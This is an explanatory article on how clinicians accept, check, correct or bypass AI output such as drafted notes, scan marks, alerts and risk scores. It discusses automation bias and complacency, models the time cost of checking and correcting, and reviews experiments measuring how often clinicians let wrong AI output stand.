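# Designing clinician override of AI output: the cost of correction and the risk of automation complacency

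## What clinicians do with AI output, and how their oversight fails

Clinical AI is software that gives health professionals ready-made work, such as a drafted consultation note, an outline around a tumour, a prescription warning or a risk estimate. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) contrasts these systems, which supply an interpretation as well as data, with older instruments such as laboratory analysers, which leave the interpreting to the clinician. The usual safeguard is the clinician, whom the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) describes as the "final filter" who accepts, rejects or revises the software's output. AHRQ adds that this arrangement assumes people review such output effectively and consistently, which they don't always do.

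An override is any act by which a clinician changes, replaces or rejects an AI output. The time and effort it takes depend largely on the interface, and clinicians often have little of either to spare.

For example, a doctor and her last patient of the afternoon might agree to halve the patient's dose of bisoprolol, a heart drug, from 5 mg a day to 2.5 mg. An ambient scribe (software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note) then produces a tidy note that gives the dose as 5 mg. The error doesn't look odd, because 5 mg is an ordinary dose and was this patient's dose until an hour ago. The doctor can approve the note by clicking a "sign" button below the text.

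A clinician can accept the draft, letting it take effect unchanged. She clicks the same button whether she has read every line or none. She can correct it, changing the dose and keeping the rest. She can bypass it, closing the draft and writing the note herself. Or she can defer the decision, leaving the draft unsigned until the evening or passing it to a colleague. (Deferring to the software, by contrast, amounts to accepting.) Correcting and bypassing are both overrides. Deferring only postpones the decision, and it probably makes the eventual check harder, because by evening she has to compare the draft with a fading memory. AHRQ similarly worries that clinicians who rely on scribes may recall patients' details less well than if they had written the notes themselves.

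### Four kinds of output

The same responses look different for different kinds of output. Drafted text, such as notes, letters and replies to patients, can contain a wrong statement, like the bisoprolol dose, or have missing content, like an allergy that the patient mentioned but the draft leaves out. Missing content is hard to catch because there is no wrong text on the page to notice.

Some AI tools draw marks or contours on scans. A mark might be a box around a possible cancer on a chest radiograph. A contour is a line around a tumour or an organ, which radiotherapy staff use to plan where the radiation goes. Overriding a contour means redrawing some or all of it. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* treats overreliance as one of the risks to weigh, alongside contour quality, before calling a contour clinically acceptable.

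Alerts interrupt the clinician with a warning, for instance of a drug interaction or possible sepsis. Accepting an alert usually means doing something, such as cancelling a prescription or ordering a test, so it is often quicker to dismiss it. Drafts differ in that accepting them is the quickest option.

Recommendations and scores propose a diagnosis, a treatment or a level of risk. In a review of automation complacency in health care, Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues (2025) give the example of a discharge-planning algorithm that might clear a patient for physical therapy at home, although the patient can't walk on level ground and lives in a walk-up with stairs at the entrance and inside. The recommendation could be sound given the data in the medical record. If the stairs aren't in the record, a clinician who checks the recommendation only against the record will find nothing wrong with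 it.

### Two senses of "ignoring"

A complaint to a hospital manager that doctors are ignoring errors in the AI scribe's drafts could mean that doctors sign the drafts without fixing them, or that they have given up on the drafts and type their own notes. Both practices spare doctors the work of correcting drafts, but the consequences for patients are quite different.

If the doctor leaves the error in place, 5 mg goes into the record. A pharmacist or the next hospital doctor may copy it from there, and the patient may go on taking twice the intended dose. If she sets the tool aside, she avoids that error but may make her own, and any benefit the tool would have added is lost. With a note, that benefit is mostly the doctor's time, but with a scan it could be the detection of a cancer she would otherwise miss. In MASAI, a randomised trial of AI-supported mammography screening in Sweden that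 Sánchez reviews, readers with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard reading. A reader who routinely bypassed such a tool would presumably miss some of those additional cancers.

When a clinician signs a draft without correcting it, or abandons it, the developer learns nothing about the error. In the usage data, a signed draft with the wrong dose looks the same as one with the right dose. An abandoned draft shows up at most as low usage, which could just as easily come from a slow login. A correction shows where the error was and what should have been there, but only if the software saves the edit and somebody looks at it. If most clinicians either sign drafts unchanged or stop using the product, its acceptance rate can therefore be high among the remaining users while errors continue to go unreported.

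### Names for the failures

Overreliance means accepting wrong output, and underreliance means rejecting correct output. Both terms describe results, so applying them requires an independent way of knowing the right answer, and neither explains how the clinician reached the decision. Sánchez proposes a continuum of the habits that lead to these results. At the calibrated end, the clinician forms hypotheses before consulting the system, treats its output as one piece of evidence and investigates any disagreement. At the uncalibrated end, the clinician anchors on the output and defers to it when they disagree. The two ends are conceptual, and Sánchez does not claim to have observed two types of clinician.

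Automation bias means giving automated advice more weight than it deserves, so that the clinician misses or discounts contrary evidence. Automation complacency means monitoring an automated system too little, typically because it is usually right. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology* analyses a drug mix-up that illustrates the difference. The patient was supposed to get Dilantin, a brand of the anti-seizure drug phenytoin. A pharmacy staff member accepted diltiazem, a heart drug with a similar-looking name, as the correct drug in the order-entry system. A nurse later noticed that the dispensing cabinet's display disagreed with a handwritten entry on the patient's medication record, but trusted the display.

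This was ordinary hospital automation, but the nurse's error is a very clear example of automation bias. The nurse was monitoring and found the contrary evidence, then gave it too little weight. If the nurse had never compared the display with the record, "complacency" would be the better word.

Researchers also sort errors by their form. A commission error is acting on wrong automated advice, and an omission error is failing to act because the automation gave no prompt. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* defines commission errors slightly more narrowly, as cases where the clinician already has information that contradicts the advice. The doctor who signs for 5 mg arguably still qualifies, since she was in the room when they agreed on 2.5 mg. She would make an omission error if she skipped a kidney test that she normally orders, because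 no alert reminded her. Omission errors are easy to confuse with missing content, which is a defect in the draft, though a draft that lacks the allergy can lead the clinician to make an omission error.

*Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, by Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, reports an experiment on the first automation failure after a run of correct performance. It ties incorrect advice to automation bias and missing advice to complacency. This pairing is useful for designing experiments but fits the clinic less well. A doctor who signs the wrong dose without reading it has formally made a commission error, but she made it through complacency.

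### From cockpits to clinics

Most of this vocabulary comes from aviation. Complacency is an older idea than automation bias, and people questioned it early on. *Complacency*, an article from the aviation-safety consultancy Aerossurance, quotes a 1981 paper by Earl Wiener, who questioned in its title whether the term is useful for air safety. According to the definition the article quotes, experience, training and knowledge contribute to complacency even though they should prevent accidents, and complacent crews then hurry through checklists and watch their instruments less closely. In the 1990s the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka developed the idea of automation bias while studying automated aids for pilots. They described it as a decision-making shortcut in which a person uses the aid's output instead of searching carefully for information, and said it led to both omission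 and commission errors.

For years researchers studied complacency and automation bias separately. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the experiments on both in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and proposed attention as the common element. They found that complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and the manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. The automated task is the natural one to neglect because it is reliable. Someone attending to another task may never look at the evidence that the automation is wrong, or may look at it without taking it in. On this account, busy experts are vulnerable too. Janhonen and colleagues, who draw on the same model, conclude that experts are no better protected than amateurs.

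Medicine borrowed the concept of automation complacency and largely kept the account of when it occurs. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* reports that people are least likely to catch a decision-support system's errors when the system has generally been reliable, when they are juggling several tasks, and when they are at the end of a shift. All three conditions apply to the doctor with the bisoprolol note if her scribe is usually reliable. The same paper reports that automation bias is strongest when the system advises that a case is normal. Such errors are hard to catch because a false "normal" gives the clinician no reason to look again.

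The main work linking the fields is a systematic review by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), in *Automation bias*, which concentrated on health care. Most of the research they found showed better overall performance with decision support, but they noted that people often failed to recognise the new errors such systems can introduce. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*, a legal article, reports that the review covered 74 papers and quotes its conclusion that automation bias "appears to be a fairly robust and generic effect across research fields". Clinicians dropped their own correct decision for wrong advice in between 6% and 11% of cases, according to PSQH, which cites the same review.

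A pilot watches one continuous process, whereas a doctor makes separate decisions about different people, so findings about how often someone checks a gauge may not apply to how someone reads a note. Sánchez, who reviewed the more recent clinical studies, concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single studies or studies with limited designs, and doesn't establish how large or lasting the effects are.

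### A bias, or a sensible saving of effort?

Calling someone complacent implies that they should have checked more. In 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected that calling operators complacent blames them for failing to detect a signal, when "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design" (quoted by Aerossurance). The objection is strong partly because nobody can check everything. A doctor with forty drafts and time to read only ten closely will miss errors in the other thirty, however well she picks the ten. A missed error alone doesn't show that she checked too little, because that depends on how much checking would have been right.

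Gemma Innes-Jones's 2012 paper, as summarised by Aerossurance, describes an operator who weighs the lower workload from monitoring less against the perceived risk that the automation will fail. Janhonen and colleagues similarly argue that people tend to adopt a mental shortcut if it saves effort and is right most of the time. A doctor who skims a draft after reading 199 good ones is therefore behaving much as most people would.

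*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* tries to supply the missing standard for judging whether monitoring is complacent. It models a flight simulation in which participants handle several tasks, one of them automated, and scores how efficiently they divide their attention. The best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. Participants with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently, which at first looks like complacency. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, whereas complacency should lead people to check less as their trust builds. If the best strategy doesn't depend on reliability, though, high reliability alone is no reason to check less, at least in that simulator.

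Some of the clinical evidence also fits poorly with the idea that clinicians accept AI output deliberately to save effort. Janhonen and colleagues describe a 2023 randomised crossover study in which wrong AI output misled clinicians at every level of expertise, and the clinicians interviewed afterwards denied that it had. People who had knowingly accepted less accuracy to save time would presumably be able to say so. Sánchez cites a trial in which erroneous advice still misled physicians who had training in AI literacy. The nurse with the dispensing cabinet had already done the checking, and so saved almost no effort.

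Both explanations are probably right about different errors. Even where saving time is reasonable, that judgment depends on what the clinician believes about the system, which can be out of date. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes a usually reliable model that produces a confident, wrong estimate of low cancer risk for a patient unlike those in its training data. The busy clinician's good grounds for trusting the model in general don't apply to this patient. It also matters that the clinician or the hospital gains the time saved while the patient bears the risk.

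The right design depends on whether oversight fails because of biased judgement or because checking takes too much effort. If the trouble is bias, a better display of the evidence won't be enough, because the clinician may look at it and discount it. It then makes more sense to use cognitive forcing, a step that makes the user think before accepting, such as having the clinician commit to a view before seeing the AI's answer. If the trouble is effort, that step adds to the load and may push clinicians to sign faster or abandon the tool. The better remedy is to make checking easier, for example by putting the recorded words "two point five" next to the dose in the draft.

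Innes-Jones distinguishes people who don't perceive a risk from those who perceive it and tolerate it. Information about the system's actual errors might help the first group, but it will do little for a doctor who already knows the error rate and has eleven minutes left for nine notes. Janhonen and colleagues argue that accountability, working conditions and lower cognitive demand can all reduce complacency, even if the underlying bias remains. They also describe a problem that no change in the clinician's attitude can fix. If a system is so complex that nobody could assess the factors behind its recommendation within a reasonable clinical time, the clinician's approval is a formality, and a product sold as decision support has become what they call decision substitution.

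A designer can often tell which problem a product has by asking whether the clinicians who accepted a wrong output had looked at the evidence against it. If a doctor never opened the part of the transcript where the dose was discussed, the designer should start by making it quicker and easier to open. If the doctor read it and signed for the wrong dose anyway, a faster link to the transcript won't help.

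## What it costs to accept, check, correct or bypass an output

Whether a doctor opens the transcript to check a dose depends partly on how long that takes. Card, Moran and Newell (1980), in *The Keystroke-Level Model for User Performance Time with Interactive Systems*, proposed a simple way for designers to estimate such times before building the product. The designer lists every small action the task requires, gives each a standard time and adds up the times.

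In *Using the Keystroke-Level Model to Estimate Execution Times*, Kieras (1993) recommends these times for a typical user: 0.28 seconds to press a key, 1.1 to point at something with the mouse, 0.2 to click, and 0.4 to move a hand between mouse and keyboard. A routine mental step, such as finding a word on the screen or confirming an entry, takes 1.2 seconds. The designer also adds any time the user spends waiting for the computer.

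Suppose the doctor with the bisoprolol note has noticed that it gives the dose as 5 mg instead of 2.5 mg.

| Step | Sign (seconds) | Fix one dose and sign (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Decide to fix the dose and find it | – | 1.2 |
| Point to the "5" | – | 1.1 |
| Double-click to select it | – | 0.4 |
| Move hand to keyboard | – | 0.4 |
| Recall the right dose | – | 1.2 |
| Type "2.5" | – | 0.84 |
| Look over the new entry | – | 1.2 |
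| Move hand back to mouse | – | 0.4 |
| Decide to sign | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Point to the button | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Click | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| **Total** | **2.5** | **9.2** |

Correcting the dose adds a little under seven seconds. DePaul University's *Constants and Rules for performing a GOMS Keystroke Analysis* lists slightly different times (0.2 seconds for a key or mouse button, 1.35 for a mental step), but these give totals of about 2.7 seconds without the correction and 9.6 with it, so the choice of values makes little difference. The number of places to fix matters more. If the software has also copied the wrong dose into the medication list and the patient's letter, the doctor must make three corrections, which take about 20 seconds.

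### Adding reading and thinking time

These totals leave out most of the work. MacKenzie (2003), in *Motor Behaviour Models for Human-Computer Interaction*, notes that the method predicts only how long an expert takes when nothing goes wrong. The standard mental step covers a routine pause of about a second, and Kieras explicitly excludes long or difficult thinking from it. He suggests imagining that the user has already done the hard thinking and written the result on a yellow pad, so that the designer can time the interface separately. In the bisoprolol example, "2.5 mg" is already written on the pad, so the seven seconds cover only correcting the dose, not the checking the doctor did to find out that 5 mg was wrong.

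A clinician who reads four words a second needs 40 seconds to read a 160-word note, and longer if she opens the transcript to settle a doubt. These figures are assumptions, and a designer with a working product should time real clinicians instead.

Reading the 160-word draft and fixing the dose in three places takes about 60 seconds. Typing the same number of words from scratch takes about 960 keystrokes, or four and a half minutes at Kieras's speed. But a doctor writing her own version may be content with 40 words, which she can type in about 67 seconds. One or two more errors in the draft would then make it quicker to close it and start again. Long drafts therefore encourage bypassing even when they are fairly accurate.

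Practice also changes the time and effort a task takes. Kieras models a new and an experienced user deleting the same file. The new user takes about twice as long and needs seven mental steps instead of two. Much of the difference comes from verification, which experienced users skip, "sometimes making errors as a result". A doctor who has used a scribe for a year will probably sign faster than a novice because they also skip verification.

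### When checking pays

A simple model shows how the time needed to check and correct an output might affect what a clinician does. It has two stages because she has to decide whether to check the output before she can decide whether to correct it. Let p be the chance that an output contains an error and d the chance that a check finds it. Let v be the number of seconds she spends on a check and k the number she spends on a correction. Let L be the number of seconds of her own time she would give up to stop one error from going through uncorrected.

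If she signs without checking, her expected cost is p × L. If she checks, she always spends v. She also spends k when she finds an error, and she still bears L when she misses one. That comes to v + p × d × k + p × (1 − d) × L. Checking is cheaper than not checking when

p × d × (L − k) > v.

The second stage begins once she has noticed an error. She fixes it only if that particular error seems to matter more than k.

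*Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026), a simulation study, combines checking and any correction that follows into a single cost. Separate costs are more useful to a designer, because reducing one has very different effects from reducing the other. d is 0.8 throughout the table below.

| Case | p | v | k | Checking pays only if L exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.05 | 40 | 20 | 1,020 seconds (17 minutes) |
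| Quicker checking | 0.05 | 10 | 20 | 270 seconds (4.5 minutes) |
| Quicker correction | 0.05 | 40 | 5 | 1,005 seconds (just under 17 minutes) |
| More accurate AI | 0.01 | 40 | 20 | 5,020 seconds (84 minutes) |

The numbers are illustrative, and 17 minutes is not an estimate of what doctors think an error is worth. The example is meant to show how differently the threshold responds to each change. When errors are rare, making correction quicker does almost nothing to encourage checking, because the clinician has to check every draft but corrects only those in which she finds an error. At the starting point, that is one draft out of 25, so for each error she finds, she spends 1,000 seconds checking and 20 seconds fixing it.

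The time a correction takes determines whether a doctor fixes a small error she has already noticed. Suppose the AI's draft says that a cough began two weeks ago when the patient said three, and the doctor thinks the mistake is worth ten seconds of her time. She will correct it if the fix takes five seconds but leave it if the fix takes 20.

### How better accuracy can leave more errors

In the last row of the table, better AI doesn't reduce the share of signed notes with errors, because the clinician stops checking. At the starting point, she checks every draft but misses a fifth of the errors, so 1% of her signed notes contain one. If the AI improves until only 1% of drafts contain an error and she stops checking, she saves 40 seconds a draft, but 1% of her signed notes still contain an error and her patients don't benefit.

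A smaller improvement in the error rate can leave more errors in the signed notes. Suppose the clinician values an uncorrected error at 2,000 seconds and the error rate falls from 5% to 2%. Checking is now worthwhile only if she values an error at more than 2,520 seconds, so she stops, and the share of signed notes with an error doubles from 1% to 2%. She is still better off by her own valuation, because her expected loss per draft falls from about 61 seconds to 40. To keep the threshold at its original 1,020 seconds, the designer would have to cut checking time in proportion to the error rate, from 40 seconds to 16.

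*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) gets a milder result from a model in which workers choose how long to check as well as whether to. A worker who knows the true error rate spends less time checking as the AI improves, and the rate of uncorrected errors stays constant until checking is no longer worth the time. In the paper's main example, an error takes five minutes on average to find, ten minutes to repair, and ten hours to deal with if it gets through. Checking is then no longer worth the time when fewer than about 0.85% of drafts contain an error.

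Clinicians rarely know the error rate, though, and act on what they believe it to be. Lijo calculates that a clinician would have to check 352 drafts and find no errors to be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.85%. By the same arithmetic, a doctor who has seen 199 good drafts in a row can rule out only error rates above about 1.5%, but she may feel much surer than that.

Lijo also tested the effect of an overly optimistic belief by having an AI reviewer check AI-written briefs containing nine figures each. When the instructions understated the drafting system's error rate by a factor of ten, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs, instead of none. This tests the arithmetic on software whose instructions state the costs explicitly, so it isn't direct evidence about people. The reviewer switched between checking and not checking rather than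 gradually checking less, which is closer to the two-stage model than to Lijo's own.

The two-stage model can represent automation bias, like that of the nurse with the dispensing cabinet, only as a low d. If d falls from 0.8 to 0.4, checking is worthwhile only when L is above 2,020 seconds. The model also treats each draft separately, ignoring any limit on the doctor's total time. L reflects how much she minds the error, including any fear of liability, rather than how much it harms the patient.

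### Accepting will almost always be quicker

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a work on AI programming tools, states the design goal this way: "Verification must be cheaper than uncritical acceptance." Measured in keystrokes, this is almost impossible, because signing takes one click. Even if the software marked the dose as doubtful and offered "2.5 mg" as a one-click replacement, replacing it and signing would take about five seconds, compared with 2.5 seconds for signing alone.

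The slogan makes more sense if we count the errors that acceptance lets through. At the starting point, a clinician who treats an uncorrected error as a loss of 1,020 seconds has an expected loss of 51 seconds each time she signs without checking. But she doesn't feel that loss when she clicks. The consequences reach her later, if at all, and someone else may discover the error without telling her. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* similarly argues that shallow review becomes rational for programmers when the consequences of a missed defect feel remote, even if they intend to be careful.

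A designer can still narrow the gap, mostly by making checking quicker. The designer can also add effort to acceptance, as cognitive forcing does, but this changes the comparison only if the effort falls more heavily on people who don't check. A box that everyone must tick before signing adds the same effort whether or not a doctor checks the draft, so it doesn't make checking more attractive. If the "sign" button stays locked for ten seconds, a doctor can use the wait to read the draft. The extra time she needs for checking falls from 40 seconds to 30, and the threshold above which checking is worthwhile falls from 1,020 seconds to 770. Both measures make the tool more tedious and may lead some doctors to bypass it.

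Making an output easier to correct than to bypass is often the more realistic goal. With an AI scribe, this might mean shorter drafts, or a dose that updates throughout the note when the doctor changes it once, so that she would have less reason to abandon a flawed draft. This is harder with alerts, because better design cannot make rewriting a prescription quicker than closing the alert.

### Testing the cost account with mazes

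*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) provides the main experimental support for this view. In five studies, 731 online workers in the United States had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot tests. The researchers measured overreliance as the share of wrong suggestions that participants accepted.

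Some participants also got an explanation, which showed the AI's route to the exit. When the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who followed it could see the mistake.

Study 1 (340 people) varied the size of the maze. Among participants who saw only a suggestion, overreliance was higher in medium mazes than in easy ones. Highlighting the route on the maze reduced overreliance in the hardest mazes but made no difference in easy ones, since people could solve those at a glance. The researchers had predicted both results. They had also expected highlighting to reduce overreliance in medium mazes, and differences in how much people enjoy difficult thinking to matter, but they found neither effect.

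In study 2 the researchers made the explanation harder to use. They gave 170 new participants the route in words ("left, up, right, up") and compared them with the 170 people from study 1 who had seen it highlighted. The written directions contained the same evidence, but participants had to trace them through the maze themselves. Overreliance was lower with highlighting in both medium and hard mazes. In an exploratory analysis, the written route was no better than no explanation.

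Study 3, by contrast, made errors as obvious as possible. One group of 16 people saw a route that stopped where it hit a wall, and another group of 15 saw a route that turned blue beyond the wall. Overreliance in the blue-route group was 0%, but the group was small and the researchers had not registered any hypotheses beforehand. The other 255 of the study's 286 participants came from the earlier studies.

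In Study 4, 114 people solved hard mazes for one cent per correct answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. They overrelied less when the reward was higher. Highlighting the route again reduced overreliance, and its estimated effect was larger than that of the higher pay (2.47 against 0.93 on the scale of the statistical analysis, not in percentage points). The two estimates come from separate analyses, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that making errors easy to see can reduce overreliance more than giving people a stronger incentive to check.

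In study 5 (76 people), the researchers measured how much participants would pay for an explanation. Participants chose repeatedly between a maze with only a suggestion, which earned 100 credits (worth ten cents at most), and a maze with an explanation, which earned fewer. They gave up about 17 more credits for the explanation in medium mazes than in easy ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted route than for a written one.

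Taken together, the studies are good evidence that people check more when checking is easier or when errors cost them more. In the two-stage model, studies 2 and 3 mostly changed v and d, and study 4 changed L. None of them tested the claim that accuracy discourages checking, because the AI's accuracy was always about 80%. They also give designers little information about the cost of correction, since correcting the AI only meant choosing another exit.

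Much of this may not apply to clinicians. The participants were laypeople doing a low-stakes puzzle that some of them enjoyed, in sessions of about 20 minutes, and everything they needed to catch an error was on the screen. A doctor may have to check a draft against a half-remembered conversation, and a correct quotation from the transcript won't show that the draft has left something out. Vasconcelos and colleagues say their findings may not hold where stakes are high or explanations imperfect, and that small changes to the interface, such as a progress bar, altered the results of their pilot studies. They also cite a study in which clinicians had no time to examine explanations of individual predictions and asked for evidence of clinical validation instead. Those clinicians were also weighing the effort of checking, which was great enough that they wanted someone else to do it in advance.

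### Attention costs and radiologists

Economists have built more general models in which attention takes effort, and they often use radiologists as an example. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) starts from a 2023 study by Agarwal and colleagues. Radiologists in that study received AI probabilities that they knew were well calibrated (findings that the AI rated at 30% were present about 30% of the time). Many still overrode confident predictions with less accurate judgements of their own.

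In Gans's model, a user can act on what she already believes or spend attention processing the tool's output. The more information the output contains, the more attention it takes. She uses the tool only if it improves her decision enough, per unit of information, to justify that attention. She may therefore ignore a very informative score because it is tiring to interpret. Under time pressure, a cruder output can help more, such as a flag already set to balance missed disease against false alarms.

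This account of bypassing isn't the only explanation for how the radiologists behaved. *Attribution and Persuasion* (2024) cites the same study as evidence of overconfidence. A simpler display should help if radiologists override good advice because probabilities take effort to use, but if they do it because they overrate their own judgement, they may just reject the advice faster.

Advice can also change how much other evidence a clinician gathers. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, model a decision maker who sees AI advice and then decides whether more information is worth gathering, as when a clinician reads a risk score before ordering tests. They prove that if the patient can be in only two states, the advice never makes the final decision worse on average, even if the clinician investigates less, but that with three states it can. In their example, treatment helps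 patients with severe disease, helps low-risk patients slightly and harms patients with a contraindication. The advice can make the clinician confident enough to stop investigating, when without it she would have gathered information that improved her choice.

In *Human and Machine*, Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt (2024) analyse a related problem and find that highly accurate machine input can lead people to put in more effort when they are most constrained, for instance by time pressure or multitasking. A radiologist who would have only glanced at a scan, for example, might look harder because the software has marked a region worth examining. In the two-stage model, by contrast, accuracy discourages checking because the only use of checking is to find the AI's errors.

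## How often clinicians let wrong AI output stand

The maze experiments tested laypeople on a puzzle. Other researchers have given clinicians wrong AI output and counted how often they let it stand, with results from about one time in seven to nine times in ten. The results vary partly because clinicians and tasks differ, and partly because of how the studies count, since a clinician who gets a case wrong after wrong advice might have got it wrong without it.

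### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with help from a purported AI system. The radiologists gave each mammogram a BI-RADS category, a standard code for breast-imaging findings that helps doctors decide what to do next. The system's first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists some reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

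| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience barely affected radiologists' accuracy when the AI's suggestion was right, but it helped a lot when the suggestion was wrong. Even so, the very experienced group got more than half of the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions wrong. Radiologists in that group had more than 15 years' experience on average, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

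The study has no unaided readings for comparison, a limitation the researchers acknowledge, according to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging. Some of the 12 mammograms may have been hard to classify even without AI, which could explain part of the 60-percentage-point gap but seems unlikely to explain all of it.

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) compared the same readers with and without Lunit, a commercial AI product. Ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI and then read them again with it six weeks later. The researchers chose the cases so that the AI was wrong in 28 of them. It missed 14 cancers and marked something suspicious on 14 mammograms without cancer.

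Of the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers caught a median of 10 (71%) without the AI and between five and six (39%) with it. But they did better with the AI on the mammograms with false marks, correctly clearing 39% instead of 21%.

The difference in checking effort might explain why the AI's misses misled readers and its false alarms didn't. A reader can check a false mark by looking at the marked spot, but finding a missed cancer means searching the whole image, much as a doctor has to search her memory for an allergy that a draft leaves out. Alternatively, readers may have become more reluctant to call women back in the second round, which would have made them miss more cancers and clear more healthy women whatever the AI had marked. The study can't easily separate these explanations because everyone read without AI first.

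The eye-tracking data don't establish why readers missed cancers. On the missed cancers, readers' eyes paused on 0.44 points a second with AI, compared with 0.47 without. This decrease of about 6% hardly seems enough to make readers miss four or five cancers out of 14, so some of them may have looked at the cancer and judged it differently.

AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports on a pilot study in which cases with no visible marks took a median of 25 seconds to read, and cases with four or more took 34. If the marks account for the whole difference, checking each one takes about two seconds.

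Taib and colleagues selected nearly half of their cases because the AI had got them wrong, so their results provide little evidence about its net effect. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, an eye-tracking study of 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer, radiologists were better at telling cancers from other cases when they had an approved AI system.

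### A biased model and wrong language-model advice

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked them to judge how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. The participants worked in 13 US states and included hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. According to The Hospitalist, the researchers randomly assigned 226 of them to see AI predictions with explanations and 231 to see predictions alone. Each clinician also diagnosed two cases without AI as a baseline, according to Physician's Weekly (2023).

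A standard model with explanations raised diagnostic accuracy by 4.4 percentage points over the baseline, while a systematically biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, and explanations did not reverse the drop. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations clearly showed the biased model relying on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

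The loss is much smaller than the gap in the mammogram experiment, but the two figures measure different things. Jabbour and colleagues compared clinicians' accuracy with their own unaided accuracy, whereas Dratsch and colleagues compared accuracy on cases with right and wrong suggestions. The clinicians in Jabbour's study also knew the patient's symptoms, so the AI's prediction was only one of several pieces of evidence.

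Wrong advice from language models has similar effects. In the 2025 randomised trial that Sánchez cites, it misled even physicians trained in AI literacy. The training may still have helped, since untrained physicians might have done worse, but the result suggests that a hospital can't rely on such training to ensure that physicians catch a model's errors.

*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) describes a simulation in which radiology residents assessed breast images alongside a language model's estimate of cancer risk. They chose the correct management in 126 of 150 assessments when the estimate was right, and in 101 when it was deliberately wrong. The share of correct BI-RADS categories fell less, from 72.7% to 62.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. The wrong estimates may therefore have affected residents' management decisions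 more than their reading of the images.

### Drafted replies to patients

Biro and colleagues (2025) tested 20 primary care doctors on 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors. The doctors sent between 35% and 45% of the erroneous drafts without editing them. If every doctor handled every draft, seven to nine of the 20 sent each erroneous draft unedited.

This figure is the minimum share of errors that got through, because a doctor can edit a draft without correcting the error, for example by softening the tone of a reply but leaving in a wrong dose. The figure also doesn't measure how many doctors would have made the same mistake if they had written the reply themselves, although for many kinds of error presumably very few would have.

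There is little other research of this kind. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies, of which 88 concerned diagnostic interpretation and only 11 concerned administration and documentation. Four of those 11 checked the output against an external correct answer. Researchers have therefore paid the least attention to drafted text, where accepting the output saves the clinician the most work.

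### Specialists who mostly kept their own answers

In other studies, clinicians instead rejected good advice. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, asked 223 dermatologists to judge 24 images of skin lesions. The dermatologists rated each image on a slider from "definitely benign" to "definitely malign", saw the AI's rating, and could then change their own. The researchers told them that the AI was 80% accurate and made it wrong on five of the images.

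Because everyone answered twice, the study can separate the errors that the AI caused from those that dermatologists would have made anyway.

| First answer | AI advice | Cases | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 2,853 | 2,847 |
| Right | Wrong | 569 | 487 |
| Wrong | Right | 1,384 | 139 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 546 | 3 |

Dermatologists abandoned a right answer after wrong AI advice in 82 of 569 cases, or about 14%. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they took its advice only 10% of the time. Their overall accuracy rose from about 64% to 65%. They would have been right 79% of the time if they had accepted every suggestion.

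The table also shows that a study can mislead if it doesn't record unaided answers. Dermatologists gave a wrong final answer in 625 of the 1,115 cases with wrong advice (56%), but in 543 of those 625 they had been wrong before they saw the advice. Without their first answers, the 56% would look like strong automation bias. By chance, the images that the researchers picked for wrong advice were also harder. Dermatologists' first answers were right in 51% of those cases and 67% of the others, so much of the gap in accuracy between cases with right and wrong advice existed before the AI gave any advice.

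The researchers' scoring could hide some of the AI's influence. They counted an answer as right only if it fell clearly on the correct side of the scale, so a dermatologist who moved from 20 to 55 on a malignant lesion was still marked wrong. But on average people moved the slider only about a tenth of the way towards the AI's rating, so reliance was low by that measure too.

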